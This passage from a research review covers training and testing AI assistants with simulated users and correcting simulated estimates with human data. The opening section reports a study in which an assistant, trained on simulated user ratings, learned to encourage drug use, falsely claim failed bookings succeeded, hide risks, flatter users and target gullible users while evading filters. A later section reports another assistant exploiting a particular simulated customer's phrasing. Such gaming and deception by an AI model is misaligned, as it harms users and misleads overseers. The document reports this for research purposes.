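An early experiment on this gave the simulated users an obvious weakness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the situations at the start. Within a few rounds, it had learned to do the following:

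| Situation | What the simulated user liked | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user and even explain how |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked | To say so after an error, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Trying it, which went well in the simulation | To leave out the risks |
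| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The situation closest to ordinary advice is one where the user asks the assistant about a decision, such as whether to start smoking. If the simulated user then tries smoking, it has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to make the harmful choice much more likely. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but the mechanism would work just as well with a subtler mistake. If simulated nurses were always happy in their new jobs, an assistant could learn to play down the long journeys home.

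Few real people would approve of an assistant encouraging their drug habit, so the researchers also tried describing most simulated users as independent and the rest as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions distinguished the two groups in some other way. A simulator can therefore represent 98% of users accurately and still teach an assistant to harm the rest, with little effect on the average score.

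The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

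Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem. Scores for flattery and toxic language often stayed the same after the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the differences disappeared. Adding the safe examples improved the scores even where the assistant still encouraged harmful wishes.

These results show what training does with a given weakness, but not how common that weakness is, because the researchers built it into the simulated users and no real people took part. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to produce more harm. The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one model. But all these models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about current assistants.

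Later work found similar problems with less extreme users, such as Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers, though hindsight simulation greatly reduced the harm in that case. Even a perfectly realistic simulated user wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter, since the assistants in Kirk and colleagues' study learned flattery from real people's preferences.

### Exploiting the user when the reward is sound

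An assistant can exploit a simulated user even if it can't influence the scoring. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a system that generates customer-service tasks and, like *τ-bench*, scores them by checking a database, so the assistant gets no credit for pleasing the customer unless it completes the task.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, played the customer at two temperatures, 0.1 and 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so the customer was much more predictable at 0.1. The assistant that trained with the more predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards.

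When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the assistant's score on retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the decline. The assistant trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 stayed steady or improved and eventually passed the other assistant's.

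The researchers infer from the scores that the assistant learned phrasings that drew hints or helpful replies from that particular model. The scores fit this explanation well. A higher temperature seems to have made these phrasings harder to learn, but it only makes a simulated customer more varied, which doesn't necessarily make it more like a person.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues asked how much the choice of simulator matters to the people who eventually use the assistant. They trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judge models, scoring criteria and training method. Only the simulated user differed:

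- The basic role-player was a general model with a prompt telling it to act as a user.
- Another role-player started each conversation with a real user's first message.
- A third also received a randomly chosen habit, such as being impatient, making typos or asking side questions.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from 268,636 WildChat conversations, and it also started with real first messages.

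All four simulators used the same underlying model with 14 billion parameters, so none had an advantage in size.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn, they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. In the results below, a tie counts as half a win:

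| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player training against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator training against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator training against basic role-player training | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations with the basic role-player produced no improvement that people could detect, while training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest one. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better at following the conversation, though some found its replies too long or too literary.

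Fine-tuning may not explain the whole advantage, because the fine-tuned simulator's conversations began with real messages, while the basic role-player made up its own. The other two role-players weren't part of the human study. WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat, allows a fairer comparison. Each assistant writes the last reply, and judge models check it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of comparisons against the one trained with the role-player that also had real first messages, and 58.5% against the one whose role-player had varied habits too. So fine-tuning itself seems to help, at least by the judge models' ratings.

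The gains were largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and editing, with no significant difference in maths or programming. This makes sense if the simulated user mainly teaches an assistant to respond to what people want. It is also a reason to expect the choice of simulator to matter for advice.

### Testing with someone else's simulator

The researchers also paired each assistant with every simulator, including one that no assistant had met in training. It had learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The scores run from 0 to 100:

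| Simulated user in the test | No training | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with role-player, real openings | Trained with role-player, real openings and habits | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, real openings and habits | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
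| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. When the basic role-player is the test user, the assistant trained with it scores almost as high as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (88.5 against 88.7). When the fine-tuned simulator is the test user, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scores almost ten points lower than the other. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant in every row, including the rows for role-players that assistant hadn't trained with. A developer who can't afford a human study could use such a table to find assistants that work well only with the simulated user they were trained with.

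Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user to one trained with a role-player that used real openings. Both assistants' scores stayed about level in conversations of any length with a role-playing user, but fell in later turns with the fine-tuned user. The gap between the assistants widened in those later turns because the score of the one trained with the role-player fell faster. This fits the idea that errors accumulate, although users who keep talking for five turns may also have harder problems.

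In the human study, the advantage of training with a fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow with each turn, but there were too few choices per turn to be sure. The design may have hidden some of the growth, because both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had preferred, so neither had to deal with all of its own earlier mistakes.

### Bigger simulators, or none at all

A larger model didn't make role-playing a better form of training. These are the win rates on WildBench against the untrained assistant:

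| Simulated user in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Role-player with habits, Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3% |
| Role-player with habits, Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| Role-player with habits, Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0% |

The differences between the role-players were within the margin of error. Among the fine-tuned simulators, the largest was clearly better than the others, and even the smallest had a higher win rate than the largest role-player. Size probably helped the fine-tuned simulators because a larger model learns more from the same human messages, whereas a larger role-player only becomes more fluent. None of these simulators was close to the strongest models of 2026, so a much better model might still play a more useful user.

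The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to real conversations from the logs, and the judges scored each reply immediately. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three that had trained with role-players and tied with the one that had trained with the fine-tuned simulator (49.3%). WildBench favours this method because the benchmark also asks for one reply to a real conversation. In tests with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than this one. Still, a developer who has real conversations may do better to train on them directly than to add a role-playing user.

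The study's main limits for advice are that the assistant was small, people used it only for writing, and they only said which reply they preferred. An even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on WildBench, but the researchers didn't try a larger one. Nobody had to act on the replies, so a nurse in the study could have preferred every reply that mentioned the later start date and still never asked for that date.

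### Why fine-tuned simulators do badly in customer service

Fine-tuned simulators have been used successfully to train assistants, which seems to conflict with their low scores on Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index. The best of the four models fine-tuned to imitate users or other people, CoSER-8B, scored only 67.2 in customer service.

Size doesn't explain the low scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model slightly smaller than CoSER-8B, scored 69.5 with nothing but a prompt.

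The difference in tasks is a better explanation, since a simulated customer has a detailed scenario to follow, while the simulator in Suh and colleagues' study had only a short intent. GPT-4o's overall lead of nine points over UserLM-8b supports this, because almost all of it came from how the simulators revealed information and asked for clarification. Their writing styles were about equally unlike people's, and UserLM-8b reacted to mistakes more like people do. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle with customer service too, because its training included no long scenarios and because customers may talk differently from people in open-ended chats.

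The studies also differ in that the index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, while Suh and colleagues measure whether training with it produces a better assistant. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of resemblance with the results of training. Some, such as message length and knowing when to stop, ranked the simulators in broadly the same order as the assistants trained with them, but others, such as word length and capitalisation, did not. A simulator can therefore lose points on the index for habits that make no difference to what an assistant learns.

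The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning teaches a model how people react but makes it worse at keeping to a detailed role. The best test would be to train customer-service assistants with each kind of simulator and have real customers compare the assistants. Until then, fine-tuned simulators look like the better choice for open-ended conversations with a simple goal. The choice is harder for the nurse, because her simulator needs to react like a person and also keep track of details such as her savings lasting two months. If it loses those details, the assistant would learn to give advice that doesn't fit her situation.

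### Is the user wrong, or the judge?

A trained assistant's score can be too high because the simulated user behaves unlike a person, or because the judge model overrates the conversation. The general theory keeps these errors apart. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) divides the gap between two environments into errors in what happens next and errors in the reward. For a conversation with a single final reward, this gives:

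**total error ≤ n × e + g**

Here g is the largest possible difference between the judge's score and the correct score. A perfect simulated user would reduce e to zero but would not change g.

In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, a database check determined the reward, so the decline with a new customer must have come from the simulated user. The lies about bookings in the study by Williams and colleagues are closer to the opposite case. Like a real user, the simulated user couldn't see that the booking had failed, so a more realistic one would probably have given the same thumbs-up. Only an evaluator who knew about the failure could have corrected that rating.

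In most experiments, both errors are possible, so researchers have to change one part at a time. Naous and colleagues did this by training assistants with either a prompted or a fine-tuned simulator, and with rewards from either the simulator itself or an outside judge. Every trained version beat the original assistant. The fine-tuned simulator's own ratings and the outside judge nearly tied, which is reassuring, but the simulator had learned to rate from Gemini, so the two could share the same mistakes.

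Suh and colleagues used the same judges throughout training, so differences between their trained assistants come from the simulated users. The judges could still have overrated all of the assistants. Comparing the assistant from the basic role-player with the untrained one suggests that they did:

| Who played the user | Who judged | Trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| The basic role-player | The training judges | 88.5 against 68.5 points |
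| The fine-tuned simulator | The training judges | 72.9 against 60.9 points |
| Real users in WildBench, last reply only | Three other judge models | 55.4% of comparisons won |
| Participants in the human study | The same participants | 50.6% of comparisons won |

With a more realistic simulated user, the apparent gain fell from 20 points to 12, which is still large for an improvement that people didn't notice. Part of the remaining gain may exist because the assistant had learned to satisfy the judges' own preferences. The tasks also changed, so the table can't show exactly how much each error contributed. A more direct check would be to have the training judges score the conversations from the human study. Those conversations had real users, so if the judges still scored the trained assistant much higher than the untrained one, the fault would lie with the judges.

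## How can human data check and correct a simulation?

Developers can check a simulated user by giving people and the simulator the same situations and the same assistant, then comparing their decisions. A few hundred human decisions can also correct an average of thousands of simulated ones, although in published tests this has only slightly reduced the number of participants needed. The correction applies only to the assistant those people used, and it doesn't correct the rewards used to train an assistant.

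### Checking simulated uptake against people

A developer who wants to know whether simulated users take advice as people do could proceed like this:

1. Give people and simulated users the same situations and the same version of the assistant.
2. Record what they decide and do, as well as what they write.
3. Keep some people and some situations out of everything that goes into building the simulator, and test only on those.
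4. Run the human side more than once with different people, as Zhou and colleagues did, to see how close a simulator could get.
5. Report results separately for each group of users and each kind of advice.
6. Repeat the comparison when the assistant changes.

The first step is easy when participants play a role and harder when they bring their own problems. To simulate a nurse who asked about her own problem, for example, the developer needs a description of her situation, ideally one she gives before the chat.

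Even a simple matched comparison between simulated users and people can prevent a wasteful mistake. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms that infer stylistic preferences. The two groups' results diverged, and the researchers concluded from the human trial that the algorithms weren't worth the extra computation. The simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer, while people often cut parts of the text without rephrasing the rest.

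The third step matters because a model may have seen the test situations before. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one had compared predictions for new scenarios.

Checks that look mainly at messages can miss bad decisions. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They had a model replay real people from records of their work with AI agents on web apps, games and designs, then deliberately introduced ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work. Sets of checks from three earlier studies caught five or six of the ten. Simulated users that approved broken work even got better combined scores than the unaltered ones.

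The unaltered users could also be too easily pleased. One of them asked two agents for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. The first agent made the images and the second supplied only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of checks, which caught all ten faults. They counted a fault as caught if any one measure fell reliably, which is a generous standard. Some of the measures also failed in odd ways. For example, the unaltered simulated users talked for longer than real people, so cutting their conversations short made them look more human.

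Sabotaging the simulation would be a useful test for advice too. A developer could tell the simulated nurse to follow every suggestion and check whether her fidelity score falls. If it doesn't, the score doesn't measure how readily she follows advice.

### Making the assistant better or worse

Developers use simulators to test new assistants, so a simulator is usually used with a different assistant from the one in its training data. Counterfactual validation tests whether simulated users respond to a change in the assistant as people do. The developer makes the assistant better or worse, observes how people behave with both versions, and checks whether the simulated users' behavior changes in the same way.

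Suppose two simulators give these uptake rates:

| | Good assistant | Worse assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% |
| Simulator 1 | 62% | 61% |
| Simulator 2 | 90% | 60% |

A test with only the good assistant would favour Simulator 1, which is off by two points. But Simulator 1 barely reacts when the advice gets worse. Simulator 2 overstates uptake by half in both cases, but it's the one that would show a developer that an update had made the advice worse.

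In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected data for this kind of test at Google Research. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes with a chatbot, as if shopping for themselves, which produced 4,146 conversations. About 80% of the tasks went to a good assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant had a worse product search and instructions to subtly misinterpret keywords, focus on the shopper's least important requirement and add fun facts. After each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn and how likely they would have been to buy something.

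The shoppers noticed the difference. They reported satisfaction less often with the bad assistant (0.23 against 0.38) and frustration more often (0.16 against 0.06).

The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another also received three similar real conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages. For the counterfactual test, the second and third used only conversations with the good assistant. All three then talked to the bad one.

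The table shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each simulator and the people who used the bad assistant. This distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Behaviour | Prompt only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
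| Criticising a product | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

For comparison, two random groups of people who used the good assistant were never more than 0.095 apart on any of the 11 behaviours measured. In a Google Research article about the project, also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulators adapted much better. Meshi and colleagues write that the simulator with examples generalised best, but by their own figures the fine-tuned one did better on eight of the 11 behaviours.

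The fine-tuned simulator's small distance of 0.015 for accepting recommendations is weak evidence that it can predict whether people will take advice. Real shoppers' acceptance fell by only 10.8% with the bad assistant, which could be due to chance, so a simulator that ignored the quality of the recommendations might also have done well on this measure. A proper test of uptake needs two assistants that differ enough to change what people do.

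A simulator fine-tuned on conversations with both assistants matched the bad assistant's users less well on eight of the 11 behaviours than the simulator that had never seen those users. Training on their conversations should have improved the match, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

None of the simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations gave theirs an average probability of 0.004 of being real. The fine-tuned simulator could still react to a bad assistant in a fairly human way, which matters more for testing assistants than passing for human does.

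The shoppers' reports also show why satisfaction ratings should come from the user rather than an observer. A judge model's ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own (about 0.17). Human observers' ratings did no better (0.16), but they agreed much more closely with the judge model's (0.58). A developer who validated a judge model against human observers could easily and wrongly conclude that its ratings reflected how users felt.

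*ConvApparel* tried only one kind of bad assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* adds ten new assistant styles to the data, trains simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tests them with four others. With one of the four, which was extremely brief, people wrote 11.7 words per turn. A simulator steered by a fixed description of the whole conversation wrote 25.4 and was negative more than twice as often as people. A simulator that updated the user's state at every turn, and could also read the assistant's instructions, wrote 11.8. This is promising for simulating users of new assistants, but word counts and moods don't show whether the simulator would follow advice as people do.

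### Correcting an average with 200 people

When a simulator fails these checks, its results may still be useful if people can correct them. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 cases of someone receiving advice, and 80% follow it. The developer then recruits 200 people and simulates the same 200 cases. In this smaller set, 55% of the people follow the advice, compared with 78% of their simulated counterparts.

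Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the three numbers:

**corrected average = simulated average over all cases + average of (human − simulated) over the paired cases**

Here that is 80% + (55% − 78%) = 57%.

The same calculation can start from the human data. The people followed the advice 55% of the time, but the simulator's uptake was two points lower on their cases than on the full set. Their cases were probably slightly harder than usual, so the estimate rises by two points, to 57%. The simulator's 23-point exaggeration cancels out because the calculation uses only the difference between its two uptake rates.

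This works only if the 200 people are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 cases represent, or if the developer can reweight them to match it. The simulator also mustn't have trained on their answers.

Whether it saves any human data depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For 200 people alone, it is about 3.5 points. For the corrected average, with N simulated cases and n pairs, it is the square root of this variance:

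**variance = Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − simulated) / n**

With 10,000 simulated cases, the first part is tiny. The second depends on how well the simulator predicts who will follow the advice. If human and simulated responses are uncorrelated, subtracting one from the other adds noise. The standard error rises to about 4.6 points, and the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human data alone. With rates of 55% and 78%, the correlation can be at most 0.59, which requires every person who follows the advice to have a simulated counterpart who does too. The standard error is then about 3.0 points.

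The simulator is worth including only if its choices correlate with the people's choices at about 0.42 or higher. Of the 200 people, 110 follow the advice. If the simulator chose at random at its usual rate, it would also follow the advice in about 86 of those 110 cases. To reach that correlation, it has to follow the advice in at least 104 of them.

A weight on the simulated part avoids this risk:

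**weighted estimate = human average + w × (simulated average over all cases − simulated average over the paired cases)**

With w = 1 this is the 57% from before, and with w = 0 it is the 55% from people alone. The weight that minimises the variance is:

**w = Cov(human, simulated) / [Var(simulated) × (1 + n/N)]**

The table shows the standard error in points, followed by the number of people who would give the same precision without a simulation:

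| Correlation | Full weight (w = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 (117 people) | 3.5 (200 people) |
| 0.3 | 3.9 (166 people) | 3.4 (219 people) |
| 0.59 | 3.0 (275 people) | 2.9 (302 people) |

The best weight for a useless simulator is zero, which keeps it from doing harm. However, the developer has to estimate that weight from the same 200 pairs, and the estimate can be slightly wrong, so this protection is reliable only in large samples.

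With an unlimited number of simulated cases and the best weight, data from 200 people give an estimate as precise as data from 200 / (1 − correlation²) people would without the simulation. Doubling the effective number of people would require a correlation of 0.71, which is impossible in this example.

### Corrections in practice

Researchers have tried such corrections on survey answers and moral dilemmas. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had language models answer for participants in two American surveys, on questions about living standards, the Supreme Court and what they had eaten in the past day. Without correction, the four simulation methods missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. Correcting the estimates with 100 real answers and a tuned weight reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

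An estimate from the 100 people alone is also unbiased, so the simulated answers are useful only if they add precision. When given full weight, they reduced precision in every case, and the combined estimate was only as precise as one from 27 to 86 people without the simulation. With tuned weights, it was as precise as one from 101 to 114 people. Those weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the method made little use of the simulation.

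A much larger study had a similar result. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and others combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and that the combined data were no more informative than 11,275 human decisions would be. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

Better models might raise these correlations, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently on different days. The problem may be worse for advice, because a person's decision also depends on the conversation, which the simulator can only partly reproduce, as with the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study.

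A more accurate simulator still needs correcting if its errors are related to what the developer is studying. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When researchers treated the model's labels as human labels, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A simulator could be right about most nurses and still mislead a developer if most of its mistakes are about nurses who received one kind of advice.

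### What a corrected average can't fix

A correction applies only to the assistant that people used. *Controllable User Simulation* gives an example of how badly it can fail with another assistant. In the example, an assistant recommends one of two products at random. Shoppers buy the first product 80% of the time when it is recommended and the second 20% of the time, so half of them buy something. A simulator learns from these conversations, each labeled by whether it ended in a purchase. It reproduces the 50% purchase rate exactly, so the correction is zero.

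A new assistant always recommends the better product. Its real success rate is 80%, but the simulator still gives 50%, because the simulated purchase is determined before the assistant recommends anything. The old correction was zero, so applying it leaves the whole 30-point error.

Errors can also go the other way. If training teaches an assistant to exploit the simulated users in the earlier example, simulated uptake might rise from 80% to 95% while real uptake falls from 57% to 50%. Subtracting the old gap of 23 points would give an estimate of 72%, and the developer would think the assistant had improved.

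Applying one correction to everybody can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half the participants are under 40 and follow the advice 70% of the time, while the older half follow it 40% of the time. If the simulated rate is the same for both groups, the correction gives 57% for both. Krsteski and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the diet survey. Their correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they examined, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would help, but requires enough people from each group.

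The limitation is more serious in training. Suppose one reply to the nurse earns a reward of 0.9 and another 0.8, but she would act only on the second. Subtracting 0.23 from both gives 0.67 and 0.57, which leaves the gap unchanged. Methods such as DPO and GRPO learn from comparisons between replies, so the assistant still learns to prefer the first. Krsteski and colleagues make the same point about surveys, where the corrected average is sound but each simulated answer is as biased as before.

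A correction that varies from case to case could do better. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that uses paired cases to predict the simulator's error from the features of each case, then subtracts the predicted error. For training, the features would have to include what the assistant advised and how, so the developer would need human decisions about many kinds of replies, and training would keep producing new kinds.

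### Paying for people or retraining the simulator

Testing each new version of the assistant on people costs money. At the CollabLLM study's rate of $10 per participant, a trial with 200 people costs $2,000, and finding out what they did afterward adds weeks. The result has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to show that a simulation's estimate of 80% is wrong when the true rate is 55%, but too large to choose between two similar assistants.

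Adding simulated cases may not save money, because a correction still needs people. A simulated customer in *τ-bench* cost 23 cents in 2024, so 10,000 cases at that price would cost $2,300. With a correlation of 0.3, they would replace about 19 participants, who would cost $190. Simulated cases are more likely to save money if they are cheaper, or if each participant costs hundreds of dollars because researchers follow them for months.

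A developer can use a retrained simulator in many later tests, which spreads out the effort of retraining it. A company with its own chatbot already has fresh conversations to train on, whereas the main fine-tuned simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues was trained on chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. But training a simulator to predict whether people take up advice requires the same follow-ups as a human trial, and the developer then needs different people to test the retrained simulator.

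Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting its results. The error in the average was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. If the aim is a good simulator for further questions, they recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning. For advice, this suggests using most of the human data for trials if the developer wants to know how many people an assistant helps, and for retraining if the simulator will supply rewards.

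The gap between people and the simulator can also show when to retrain the simulator. If the gap stays near 23 points across assistants, correcting for it is enough to measure average uptake. If it changes with the assistant or the kind of advice, the simulator is reacting differently from people and needs new training data. But small trials will miss moderate changes. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the gap is between 3.0 and 4.6 points, so a rise from 23 to 28 points between two trials could easily be chance.
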